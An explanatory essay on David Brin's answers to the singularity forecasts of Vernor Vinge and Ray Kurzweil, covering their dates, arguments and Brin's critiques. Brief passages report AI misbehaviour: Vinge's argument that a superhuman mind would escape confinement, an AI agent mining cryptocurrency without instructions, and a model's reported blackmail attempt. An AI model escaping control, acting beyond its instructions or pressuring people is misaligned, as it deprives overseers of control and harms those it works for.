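# David Brin on the Singularity Forecasts of Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil

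## What did Vinge and Kurzweil predict, and how did Brin come to answer them?

The technological singularity is the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which events become much harder to foresee. People who expect it usually imagine a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at most kinds of thinking. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote the best-known statement of the idea in 1993. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, wrote several books about it and dated it to 2045. David Brin, a science fiction writer trained in physics and a friend of Vinge's, has challenged such forecasts since the 1990s. He thinks very rapid change is likely but is skeptical of much of what the idea's admirers hope to get from it.

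### Vinge's 1993 paper

Vinge had been speaking about the singularity since the 1980s, and he wrote the idea up for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a copy of the symposium text, begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after.

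The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. In *Technological Singularity*, another copy of the same paper, Vinge (1993) therefore gave a range of dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." His thirty-year forecast ran out in 2023, but the range still has a few years left. Vinge held to his estimate in a 1997 interview, which the philosopher Max More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, but added that he did not consider the event certain.

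Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might wake up together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, and biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself. All but the biological route depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement. He thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building a mind from scratch, because people already have evolution's solutions to the hardest problems.

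Vinge begins his case for a sudden break by comparing speeds. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such trials at far higher speed would outpace humans by a comparable margin. The mathematician I. J. Good had made the other half of the argument in 1965. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task can design a better machine, which can design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought Good had not followed the argument to its disturbing conclusion, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

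The paper also distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind, though later discussions often lose the distinction. A "weakly superhuman" mind thinks as a person does, only much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog, whose mind might never reach a single human insight even if it were sped up and given a thousand years of doggy living. He doubted that anyone could safely confine even a weakly superhuman machine, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would probably find a way out over years of the prisoner's own time. He also did not expect governments to stop the work, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage and a ban would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

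Vinge acknowledged that he could be wrong. At a 1992 workshop held by the company Thinking Machines, most participants thought hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years, and a minority estimated that the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, and that computers might therefore fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if this last group was right, nothing would ever wake up, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s.

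### The 1998 discussion

The economist Robin Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that talk about the singularity ranged so widely that it rarely examined any one claim. To focus the discussion on Vinge, he invited 34 people to comment, among them Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and Brin. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, Vinge, the commentators and anyone else who wished to join then argued on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Hanson conceded that many participants preferred to talk about their own idea of a singularity, in a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in a reply to him, *Re: Singularity*.

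Brin's comment set Vinge's idea in a long history of hopes for human transcendence and listed some possible futures. Vinge took the history well. He suspected that he was drawn to the subject because he wanted reason and machinery to bear out what he already longed for, and he wrote that a thinker who denies any such bias is at least self-deceiving. In response to the list of futures, he warned that his version of the singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity.

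The exchange also pushed Vinge to make a shorter and more defensible claim. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) made two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years, and once it exists, progress will take forms that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said explicitly that this leaves the world afterwards unspecified. The second point is milder than the "unknowable" of his talks and interviews. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998), who had objected to that word, found the new phrase hard to dispute.

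Vinge used the word "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He never meant that anything becomes infinite, and in his 1998 replies he denied that implication to three different commentators. The misreading is easy to make and still current. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it has shot off toward infinity. In the interview in More, Vinge said that you could explain the world of 1997 to Mark Twain in a day or two, but could never explain it to a goldfish. He thought that unaided humans would be roughly as unable to understand the world after the singularity as the goldfish would be to understand 1997.

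Others on the list proposed "horizon" as a better word. In *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, Vinge (1998) agreed that it might suit a person who had become more than human. He kept his own term because the same traveller keeps approaching a horizon, and he was not sure that a self would persist through so large a change.

How fast the change comes matters a good deal to anyone hoping to steer it. A hard takeoff is a passage from human-level to superhuman AI that takes hours to weeks. A soft takeoff is slow enough for society to react. In his message to the list Vinge ranked the possibilities as he would bet on them in September 1998, while calling the exercise foolish:

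1. a very hard takeoff, arising from computing spread finely over many small devices;
2. no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of large systems;
3. amplified human intelligence, tied with "Metaman", a gentle joining of people and machines into one larger organism.

But Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, which he told More would be "ever so much safer". He thought one of the few really deadly possibilities was a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind would win for good.

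### Kurzweil's trend

Kurzweil came to the subject from engineering. By 1993 he had pioneered optical character recognition and synthesisers that could mimic real instruments, and he later became a principal researcher at Google, according to Honigmann's (2024) review in the *Spectator*. His forecast depends on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps build the next. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) contrasted this with the long-standing expectation that the future will be much like the present. He stated the law more briefly in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), using computer chips as the example. Each generation of chips arrives about two years after the last, with twice as many components, and each component also runs faster. Because the two gains multiply, Kurzweil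 estimated that computing power for a given price doubles roughly every year.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, used the internet to show why exponential growth takes people by surprise. The Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, doubled each year from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and then 80,000, but only a few thousand scientists took any interest. Ten annual doublings multiply a number by 1,024, turning 10,000 nodes into about 10 million. Three more bring the total to about 80 million. Both three-year periods look identical on a logarithmic plot because the number of nodes rose eightfold in each, but the early one added 70,000 nodes, while the later one added about 70 million and changed ordinary life.

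Kurzweil also takes the much bolder step of applying doubling to progress as a whole. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2005) summary of one of his talks, he said that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years and that the next century will bring as much change as the last 20,000 years. That figure is about right if each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460 years' worth of progress at the starting rate. Smooth doubling gives closer to 15,000. The larger difficulty is that "progress", unlike nodes, has no obvious unit to count.

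Kurzweil was more definite about machine intelligence. From four separate estimates, he concluded that reproducing the functions of the whole human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he used the higher figure to be safe. He expected the hardware of the 2040s to exceed that figure billions of times over. For the software, he expected researchers to work out within about twenty years how the brain's several hundred regions process information. He was also stricter about extrapolation than some of his critics acknowledge. He argued that one may extend a straight line on a chart only if the chart plots time on an ordinary scale and the quantity on a logarithmic one, and only after checking that some technology is available to continue the growth.

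Kurzweil predicts that in 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the machines, as *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him. He calls this merger the "Singularity." Vinge uses the term for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, whether or not humans share in it, so on Kurzweil's timetable Vinge's singularity would come well before 2045.

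Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the later date and the merger. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he predicts that around 2045 superhuman AI will help people build brain–computer interfaces that add layers of virtual neurons, housed in the cloud, to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. The evidence and the tone are the main changes. The Cato Institute's reviewer says Kurzweil argues that events are proving his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, right. The Morning Star's review cites his remark that the reader is probably closer to the first superhuman AI than to the release of his previous book, in 2012. For someone reading in the summer of 2024, that meant superhuman AI would probably arrive before about 2036.

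### Where the two forecasts part

Vinge and Kurzweil both start from the improvement of hardware, but Vinge stresses a limit to prediction, while Kurzweil stresses a trend that can be charted. Vinge follows the trend only as far as the first superhuman mind, because he thinks the models people use to forecast fail there. Kurzweil extends it further and derives a figure for 2045. In 2006 he wrote that he meant to compare the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, and he too rejects any talk of infinity. But he believes intelligent inference can still tell us something about what lies past the horizon, which Vinge was only beginning to concede in 1998.

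They also differ over whether the singularity might fail to happen. In his 1998 replies, Vinge suggested a rule that analysts in 2050 might use to explain why there had been no singularity, though he did not claim it was true. Under this rule, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubled every year, its logarithm would rise by the same amount each year, so Kurzweil's exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in what machines can do. Vinge ranked the absence of a singularity as the second most likely outcome, whereas Kurzweil considers the singularity close to inevitable.

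### Brin's part in the argument

Brin was born in 1950 and has advanced degrees in engineering and physics. His novel *Startide Rising* won both the Hugo and the Nebula, science fiction's two main awards, according to *Brin, David* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. *DAVID BRIN's political and economic essays* lists his nonfiction book on secrecy, privacy and accountability, *The Transparent Society*.

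Brin and Vinge belonged to the same circle of science fiction writers, the "Killer B's", whose members disagreed widely about politics. They shared ideas, and in an interview with the magazine *Lightspeed*, Vinge borrowed Brin's phrase "neo-neocortex" for a computer so easy to use that it feels like another layer of the user's brain. Vinge found this route to the singularity in many ways the most attractive, because people who took it would be participants and could understand the world that followed.

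Brin's main engagements with the forecasts run as follows.

- **1998:** He comments on Vinge's concept in Hanson's discussion.
- **2011:** He speaks at the Singularity Summit, a conference at which Kurzweil also spoke.
- **2013:** Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, reprint the 1998 comments as a book chapter.
- **2024:** He gives the keynote at a conference on beneficial AI in Panama, and in March publishes a tribute to Vinge.
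- **2026:** Brin (2026), in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, argues that the structures people build around AI will settle the outcome.

He has also written a book on the subject, *AIlien Minds*.

Vinge died on 20 March 2024, aged 79, and Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died* confirmed the news from Brin's Facebook post. In the extracts in File 770, Brin defends his friend against the charge of "optimism". He wrote that people in Vinge's stories often overcame the problem in front of them, then met new ones that their success had brought. He recalled that Vinge would often ask, "What if we succeed?", and whether anyone supposed that would be the end of it. In May, after hosting a memorial, Brin (2024), in *Science Fictional musings, a roundup and some preens!*, listed the singularity, the internet, genetic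 engineering and AI among the things whose implications Vinge had foreseen "by decades". This praise does not commit Brin to Vinge's dates or to a hard takeoff.

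## How far does Brin accept that a singularity is coming?

Brin thinks a singularity is likely. He said so in his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, just after a rather deflating history of similar dreams. He based his argument on the spread of weapons, rather than on computer hardware as Vinge and Kurzweil do.

### The argument from ruin

Set out in order, his 1998 argument has four steps:

1. The means of mass destruction, from atomic bombs to germ warfare, are spreading rapidly among nations, groups and individuals.
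2. Humanity is doomed unless its sanity and wisdom also grow rapidly.
3. A world of massive technology without better accountability cannot sustain itself, so a lasting dystopia like the one in the film *Blade Runner* is not an option.
4. What remains is a leap to a higher and more knowledgeable society, self-destruction, or retreat into a traditional society that discourages risky exploration.

Brin concluded that a singularity was highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He makes much the same argument in *Probing the Near Future*, where he concedes that he may be deluded to see progress toward a saner world, then asks the reader to consider the alternative of ten billion people, many of them poor and angry, with instant access to atom bomb designs and the human genome.

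Taken literally, this is a bad argument. Passengers on a sinking ship need a lifeboat, but their need isn't evidence that the ship has one. If the only possible futures are a leap, ruin and retreat, then a leap is likely only if ruin and retreat are both unlikely, and being awful doesn't make them unlikely.

On his website, in *DAVID BRIN's speculations about the future*, Brin asks whether people can make the next generation both more ethical and vastly more powerful in science and technology, and adds, "Only that combination can save the world." This is a reasonable claim about what survival requires, but he attaches no probability to it. He may have meant it more as a call to effort than as a forecast.

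In *frequently asked questions about DAVID BRIN*, Brin puts the chance that humanity will get through the coming crises and become a careful manager of the planet at 60%. He refuses to call those odds optimistic when the alternative is horrible. That leaves about 40% for outcomes he dreads, so he evidently does not believe that an outcome is improbable just because it is awful. The 60% is not his estimate for a singularity, since people could come through their crises without ever building a superhuman mind.

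The 1998 argument has the same gap. Its second step calls for wisdom, while Vinge's singularity consists of superhuman intelligence, and neither guarantees the other. Brin's wording allowed for this, since the first future on his list was "some form of 'singularity'" or "at least a phase shift" to a more knowledgeable society. A civilization that learned to control its weapons without any machine smarter than a person might satisfy Brin, but it would not have gone through a singularity in Vinge's sense. Even if every step held, the argument would establish the need for a wiser society but leave open whether superhuman minds had any part in it.

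As evidence that the leap would come, Brin wrote that the education and good sense of Western civilization had never been higher and might go on improving rapidly. This claim bears on whether wisdom can keep pace, but he gave no measure to support it.

He has since argued more strongly that retreat is unlikely, at least for AI. In Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from his 2026 book, he considers the petitions for a moratorium on AI research. He accepts that a moratorium can work, citing the pause in genetic engineering associated with the Asilomar conference of 1975. The leading laboratories stopped work for about six months while scientists and officials agreed on safety procedures. In Brin's view, the pause worked because the important players were few, known to one another, open and mature. He sees none of those conditions in AI. Some developers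 expect trillions in profit, others work in secret, and he thinks a forced suspension would drive talent to the secret laboratories. He compares this to the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s, which drove the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen from the United States to China.

Brin offers no evidence in the excerpt for the hidden laboratories. He reports elsewhere that even Google is short of computing capacity, which suggests that a secret rival at the frontier would struggle to get enough. His point about the number of players and the size of the rewards still holds without the laboratories. But if retreat is unlikely, a leap and self-destruction both become more likely, and his argument doesn't show which likelihood rises more.

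### Vinge's replies and the longer list

Vinge responded to each of Brin's three futures. He accepted the first as his own singularity, but called his version "a limited notion" that does not rule out side effects such as the destruction of humanity. He found self-destruction quite plausible. Many people saw the 1990s as the start of a more peaceful age, but he suspected they were only a short pause before weapons of mass destruction became very widely available. He added that if intelligence tends to kill the species that has it, that would explain why humans see no sign of other civilizations (the Fermi paradox) better than the singularity does. He expected a world that retreated into tradition to have its own collapses and recoveries, and joked that 10,000 years of legacy software was almost as intimidating as anything else under discussion.

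Vinge's reply to the commentator Anders Sandberg is harder to reconcile with Brin's argument. Vinge agreed that small groups might come to use weapons of mass destruction, but thought such attacks would probably do little to slow technical progress. If so, Brin's futures are not mutually exclusive, because the world could suffer terrible attacks and still reach a singularity without growing any wiser.

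Brin later added to the list in his essay "Singularities and Nightmares". In March 2009 he was a guest on a blog whose host, George, summarised the essay in *Singularity visions* (2009). George listed four possibilities for civilization later this century: self-destruction, a positive singularity, a negative singularity, and retreat, which he described as neo-Luddism. In *Brin#2 Thoughts on the Singularity*, Brin (2009) quoted the summary without correcting it and referred readers to the essay for details.

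The new list includes "negative singularity", which covers Vinge's warning that a singularity could wipe out humanity. In 1998 that outcome could have gone under the first heading or the second, but Brin described the first as a higher society with unimaginable problems of its own, which hardly suggested extinction. The host also mentions Brin's speculations about transcendent AIs that pass through the singularity without caring about the humans who made them, and these would seem to belong under "negative singularity" too. It is unclear whether Vinge's reply prompted the change.

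The split between good and bad singularities also weakens Brin's 1998 argument. If a singularity can itself be awful, the awfulness of the other futures is a reason to work for a good singularity, but not to welcome just any singularity. Brin's website accordingly puts its remark about saving the world under the heading "pursuing the good singularity".

### Likely, but neither inevitable nor knowable

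According to the 2009 summary, Brin believes humanity is probably heading toward a singularity, but denies that it is inevitable or that anyone can know its exact nature. The 1998 comment gives reasons for both denials.

Brin doubts that a singularity is inevitable because he thinks progress depends on an unusual kind of society. Most human cultures, he wrote, actively repressed individualism, the idea of progress and suspicion of authority, because these threatened the stability on which ruling classes depended. The modern West encourages all three, but he did not think it could yet call the experiment sane. People might become so suspicious that they stopped trusting even their best institutions, and Western civilization could then break apart before it reached a singularity. In his answers to frequent questions, Brin goes further and says that the collapse of the present renaissance would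 not surprise him, since bright beginnings have failed "countless times before". Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns has no term for social cohesion, and his projections of computing power hold only if people keep building computers.

Brin was unsure what a singularity would be like because it could take many forms. In 1998 he asked whether people could design their successors to think of themselves as human, or whether humans would become obsolete. He thought there was plenty of room to argue over which type would be desirable. His uncertainty was more modest than that of Vinge, who doubted that unaided humans could understand the world after a singularity at all. Brin thought they could at least compare the possibilities beforehand and prefer some of them.

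This position irritates people on both sides. Brin told his 2009 host in an email that his singularity friends considered him "an awful grouch" and his conservative friends considered him a "godmaker freak". He still placed himself between the camps in January 2026, when he wrote of "glowering doomers" who expect vast, cold cyber-minds to crush the old world.

Brin eventually separated "likely" from "desirable", and there is good reason to do so. In 1998 Yudkowsky, another commentator, argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge found this appealing but noticed the danger, remarking that the same pairing had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true. He also allowed that the pairing is sometimes correct, and that people would have to watch events to find out.

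### Vinge's futures without a singularity

Vinge took the possibility of failure seriously enough to give a whole talk on it. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". Stewart Brand's *Vernor Vinge*, a summary for the Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, omits "non-catastrophic" and has him calling it the most likely outcome. The omission matters because Vinge said he was setting aside many plausible catastrophes.

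Vinge explained a failed singularity by supposing that nobody ever works out how to write the software. Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until buyers stop wanting better chips that no one can use. Manufacturers then slow down, and Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, ends without reaching any physical limit. Vinge called these years the "Age of Failed Dreams", and imagined nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking plaintively where the singularity was.

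Vinge described three paths from there. In "A Return to MADness", states go back to the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction, and environmental stress makes it worse. He thought it very plausible that this would happen and that it would destroy civilization. In "The Golden Age", population declines peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and civilization lasts for many thousands of years. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilization down, and it recovers each time unless one of them kills everybody. He considered this much more plausible than the golden age. He recommended self-sufficient settlements off the Earth, both as insurance and to give humanity more than one history to learn from.

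Set beside these scenarios, Brin's lists have a gap.

| What happens | Brin, 1998 | Brin's later list | Vinge, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leap | Singularity, or at least a phase shift | Positive or negative singularity | Singularity |
| Ruin | Self-destruction | Self-destruction | A Return to MADness |
| People choose to stop | Retreat | Retreat | (none) |
| People try and fail | (none) | (none) | The Golden Age, The Wheel of Time |

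Retreat, as Brin describes it, is a decision to discourage exploration. In Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, people keep exploring but machines never become intelligent. Brin's argument by elimination therefore omits a possibility that Vinge had ranked second in his 1998 bets. Vinge's Golden Age scenario is especially hard to reconcile with the argument, because in it people gain the wisdom Brin asked for without a superhuman mind. Vinge supported this scenario by observing how quickly people with hope, information and communication begin to behave more wisely than their elites.

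### The forecasts in late 2026

Unlike Vinge and Kurzweil, Brin attached no year to his claim. According to *Excerpts from The Spike*, from Damien Broderick's book, Vinge once told an audience that some enthusiasts had formed a "2014 Club", then smiled and gave the day as 13 May. His serious range ended in 2030, which is now close. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* gives his limit as 2030 "at the absolute latest", but Vinge had written only that a later date would surprise him. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, is about as near, though his date for the Singularity, 2045, is still far off.

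Vinge's symptoms are more useful than his dates. In 1998 he suggested watching how people build very large systems. If programming remained a deterministic branch of engineering, he would bet on failure. If powerful systems began to rely on unpredictable, biological methods, a singularity was probably on the way, and within ten or fifteen years animal terms might be the best way to describe the best systems. This has largely happened, though later than he guessed. Developers train today's leading models on data instead of writing out their behaviour, and cannot fully predict the result. In updates to *AIlien Minds* posted in May, Brin (2026) calls the behaviour of such systems "evolution in action" and cites an AI agent affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency without instructions. He also reports that Google cannot add computing capacity fast enough, whereas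 demand collapses in the Age of Failed Dreams.

Vinge also proposed watching the labour market for signs of an approaching singularity. The best research groups would no longer face a crippling shortage of scientists and engineers, and technological unemployment would become lasting instead of jobs moving to new sectors. Brin's book excerpt cites a 13% decline in employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but that figure alone does not show whether the workers found jobs elsewhere. The excerpt also reports a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that within five years AI could eliminate half of junior office jobs and raise unemployment to as much as 20%. If that happened and lasted, it would clearly match the unemployment Vinge described.

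The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that superintelligence will most likely not arrive this decade, and that a number of companies are quietly rehiring. If he is right, Vinge's range of dates will have ended, or nearly ended, before a superhuman mind appears. Marcus also doubts that there will ever be a single moment to call the Singularity, because intelligence has many dimensions and AI may advance much further on some than on others. Uneven progress need not prevent Good's intelligence explosion, though, because an AI could become superhuman at designing AI while still lagging behind people in some other field. It would not yet meet Vinge's 2007 definition, under which the new minds surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", but it could start the process that leads to minds that do.

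In 2026, Brin says AI is changing so fast that a book published in March needs almost monthly updates. Yet he discounted a widely reported blackmail attempt by an Anthropic model after concluding that the developer's prompt had invited it, and he declined to follow the biologist Richard Dawkins in treating such systems as conscious. He considered the biggest news to be Anthropic's Mythos, a system that finds security flaws at a prodigious rate. Defenders can repair the flaws it finds, and attackers can exploit them. This is a new form of the first step in his 1998 argument, the spread of destructive means. The second step requires people to grow wiser at a similar speed, and none of Vinge's symptoms measures that.

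## Why does Brin reject the hope of transcendence?

Brin makes three complaints about the hope of transcendence, often without separating them. He says that similar hopes have a poor record, that the people who hold them tend to look down on the society around them, and that some versions would merge everyone into a single mind. These complaints need to be assessed separately because they don't all apply to the same people.

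Brin calls the hope of transcendence "techno-transcendentalism", the belief that people can reach a higher state of being through knowledge and skill, where earlier believers relied on prayer, virtue or mental discipline. He used the term in his 1998 comment on Vinge. A year later, in *Do We Really Want Immortality?*, he applied it to people who expect to escape death by moving their minds into simulated worlds, now usually called uploading.

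### A history of similar hopes

In 1998, Brin listed several precedents for belief in the singularity. Marxists and Freudians built elaborate models of society or the mind and expected that applying them rationally would make people happier. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human animal. Enthusiasts for nuclear power in the 1950s promised energy too cheap to meter, and space colonies aroused some of the same passion in the 1970s and 1980s. His most recent example was encryption, whose admirers seemed to promise complete freedom and privacy to anyone who scrambled every message and stayed anonymous online. He then described the singularity as a belief that a huge increase in machines' ability to calculate will bring an equally huge increase in human knowledge and power.

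The list contains only disappointments, and a fair record would include successes too. Brin gives some in the 1999 essay. He imagines asking an ancient Greek or Roman to name the powers of a god, and notes that flying, lighting up the dark and watching distant events are now common. He even compares people who freeze the dead in hope of reviving them to the tinkerers who kept trying to build flying machines, some of whom were right.

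A believer's motives also don't settle whether the belief is true. If some people would expect a singularity whether or not one was coming, their expectation isn't evidence for or against one. That is a reason to ignore their enthusiasm and look harder at the evidence. Vinge drew a similar lesson from the longing he had admitted to Brin. He told Yudkowsky that knowing his bias should make him very careful in judging the conclusions.

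Nuclear reactors and encryption both work, but they did not bring limitless cheap energy or complete freedom. Brin's historical examples therefore provide little evidence about whether machines will become more intelligent than people, but they give better grounds for doubting that such machines will bring a higher state of being.

### Kurzweil's reply to the charge of faith

Kurzweil denies that he began with a religious hope. When a reader of Science Cheerleader asked about the jibe that the Singularity is "the geek Rapture", he replied that his ideas came from "a scientific analysis of technology trends". In the questions and answers accompanying *The Singularity Is Near*, he compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. Similarly, he argues, nobody can predict which company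 or product will succeed, but the overall power of information technology grows dependably. He says the book contains more than forty graphs to support this.

That is a fair answer to the harshest form of the charge. The philosopher and AI researcher Bringsjord (2011) calls believers in the Singularity "fideists", people who believe on faith alone, and doubts that science or engineering should take them seriously. Kurzweil does have evidence, whatever one thinks of his forecasting record. (He put his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower.)

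Kurzweil draws conclusions about qualities, such as love, whose growth a graph of computing power per dollar can't show. In the same questions and answers, he says that evolving systems grow exponentially in intelligence, knowledge, creativity, beauty and love, the qualities that people ascribe to God without limit. He concludes that evolution is "a spiritual process". In Religion & Ethics NewsWeekly's *Ray Kurzweil Extended Interview*, he adds that entities "become more godlike" as they evolve, without ever reaching the ideal.

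The gap matters most for uploading, and the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow found it in an interview. In *Thought Experiments*, Doctorow wrote that he could not tell whether the Singularity was "a technical belief system or a spiritual one". One step in Kurzweil's earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* relied on evolutionary programming, in which a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps those that do best on some test, and varies them to make the next generation. Doctorow asked how a machine could test which of a trillion models of a brain was most like a conscious mind, or most like the particular person whose brain had been scanned.

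Kurzweil conceded that the book had used "a sleight of hand" there. He said that his next book dealt with the problem through progress in modelling the brain region by region, which he expected to take about twenty years. The interview appeared in Asimov's Science Fiction's *Thought Experiments* (2005), so the twenty years ended in 2025. Neuroscientists still have no such set of models. Machine intelligence has meanwhile advanced very quickly through training on data instead. Kurzweil's forecast for AI has been much more accurate than his forecast for the science that uploading would need, as one would roughly expect from Brin's list of precedents.

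Kurzweil has also accepted that science alone cannot resolve questions about consciousness. In *One Half of an Argument*, his reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he wrote that this leaves a critical role for philosophy, "which we sometimes call religion".

Kurzweil appears not to have published a reply to Brin by name. He has answered other critics directly, including Lanier and, in 2006, the writer Kevin Kelly. He also devoted a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit to answering critics. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and society, complained that in the talk he cleared up common misconceptions but never engaged the smartest critics at the highest level.

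### Salvation outside society

Brin wrote in 1998 that dreams of transcendence often come with "a kind of contempt for contemporary society". Believers hope to find salvation outside the normal cultural network, which, he added, is often unkind to bright philosophers, or nerds. This is another remark about motives, but Brin turns it into an argument in his 1999 essay.

Brin does not object to longer lives, and he expects people to use technology against death. He thinks they will need it because evolution has probably used up the easy ways to extend life. Most mammals begin to decline after about half a billion heartbeats, and few reach a billion. At seventy beats a minute, a person of eighty has had about three billion. Brin therefore doubts that diet or self-denial can add much more. If they could, he argues, someone would have noticed 200-year-old monks during four thousand years of monasteries.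 This objection need not defeat Kurzweil's plan, because the health programme he recommends as the first of three "bridges" only has to keep people alive until biotechnology, and later nanotechnology and AI, can extend their lives further.

Brin objects to people who expect to reach the future by themselves. His main example is cryonics, the practice of freezing a body or just a head after legal death. He grants that future people will be able to grow new bodies and recover a mind from a damaged brain, but asks why they would want to. Some customers trust that money left to earn dividends will make them worth thawing. Brin thinks a person worth reviving would more likely have spent the money on children and posterity. He imagines the price falling to a thousand dollars, then a hundred, then five, and asks what a buyer would do to make future generations feel kindly toward them. The buyer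 might pay to freeze half a dozen poor people as well, or help build a richer and more generous world.

This is a good argument against relying on cryonics alone, because a frozen person can do nothing and depends entirely on strangers. It isn't conclusive, since societies do honour wills and keep other promises to the dead. It is weaker against uploading, because an uploaded mind could presumably work and bargain for itself. In his 1998 replies, Vinge told the commentator Gregory Benford that transcendent beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially depend on those who stayed behind. If Vinge is right, such beings could leave human society, and Brin would need another argument for why they shouldn't, because the question about revival doesn't address that.

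By October 2025 the contempt that worried Brin had become political. In *AI ‘optimists’ who are down on us*, Brin (2025) attacks a wing of Silicon Valley billionaires who, he says, have allied themselves with people calling for an end to the "failed experiment in mass democracy". They want a "CEO-monarch" with absolute power and no accountability. Brin calls this figure a "singleton king", where a singleton is a single authority that no rival can check. He links the movement to a widely shared wish for personal immortality, through AI-driven medicine or by joining with machines, the subject of a chapter in *AIlien Minds*. He argues that such benefits would normally spread to everyone, so anyone who wants to keep them for a ruling caste must first create that caste.

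Brin limits the charge to "some (certainly not all)" of the technologists in his book, and Peter Thiel, the investor, is the only one he names. His main evidence is a series of leaked lectures in which, by his account, Thiel named several people who favour global governance or restrictions on AI as possible antichrists. Opposing world government is very different from wanting a monarchy, and the lectures, as Brin describes them, do not show that Thiel wants one.

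The charge doesn't fit Kurzweil well. He told Science Cheerleader that intelligent machines are "part of our civilization", which already combined humans and machines. He also expects each new technology to start out expensive and unreliable and become almost free. He and Brin nearly agree here, since both think the benefits would ordinarily reach everybody. They differ over politics. Kurzweil observes that the wars, intolerance and scarcity of democracy in the twentieth century did not slow the growth of information technology. That may be so, but a government can still forbid people to have a cheap technology. Brin's 2025 complaint is about who will control the technology, and it would matter even if every hope of transcendence were sound.

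### One mind or many

In some visions of transcendence, people would cease to exist as individuals. The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined humanity combining into one almost godlike entity. The physicist Frank Tipler described a similar destiny in *The Physics of Immortality*, and Isaac Asimov proposed one as humanity's long-range goal in his novel *Foundation's Edge*. Brin wrote in 1998 that he had never found the idea particularly appealing, at least in the standard version, where the combined being absorbs everyone and "proceeds to think just one thought at a time".

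In *Macro-Consciousness*, Brin (2025) attributes the appeal of transcendence to the despair of writers such as Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, who saw a species of quarrelsome individuals armed with atomic weapons and came to believe that some kind of Overmind was its only possible salvation. Brin's 1998 argument starts from the same fear, and he differs from these writers mainly over what a leap to something higher should preserve. According to Brin, Asimov grew uneasy about his merged galaxy, and Brin developed that unease in his own sequel, *Foundation's Triumph*.

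Brin presents an alternative in his novel *Earth*, where people remain individuals while also contributing to a new layer of planetary consciousness. In 1998, he said this lets them have their cake and eat it too. The novel explores several versions of the Gaia hypothesis, from the idea that the biosphere regulates itself like a living organism to the much bolder idea that a planet could have a mind and a will.

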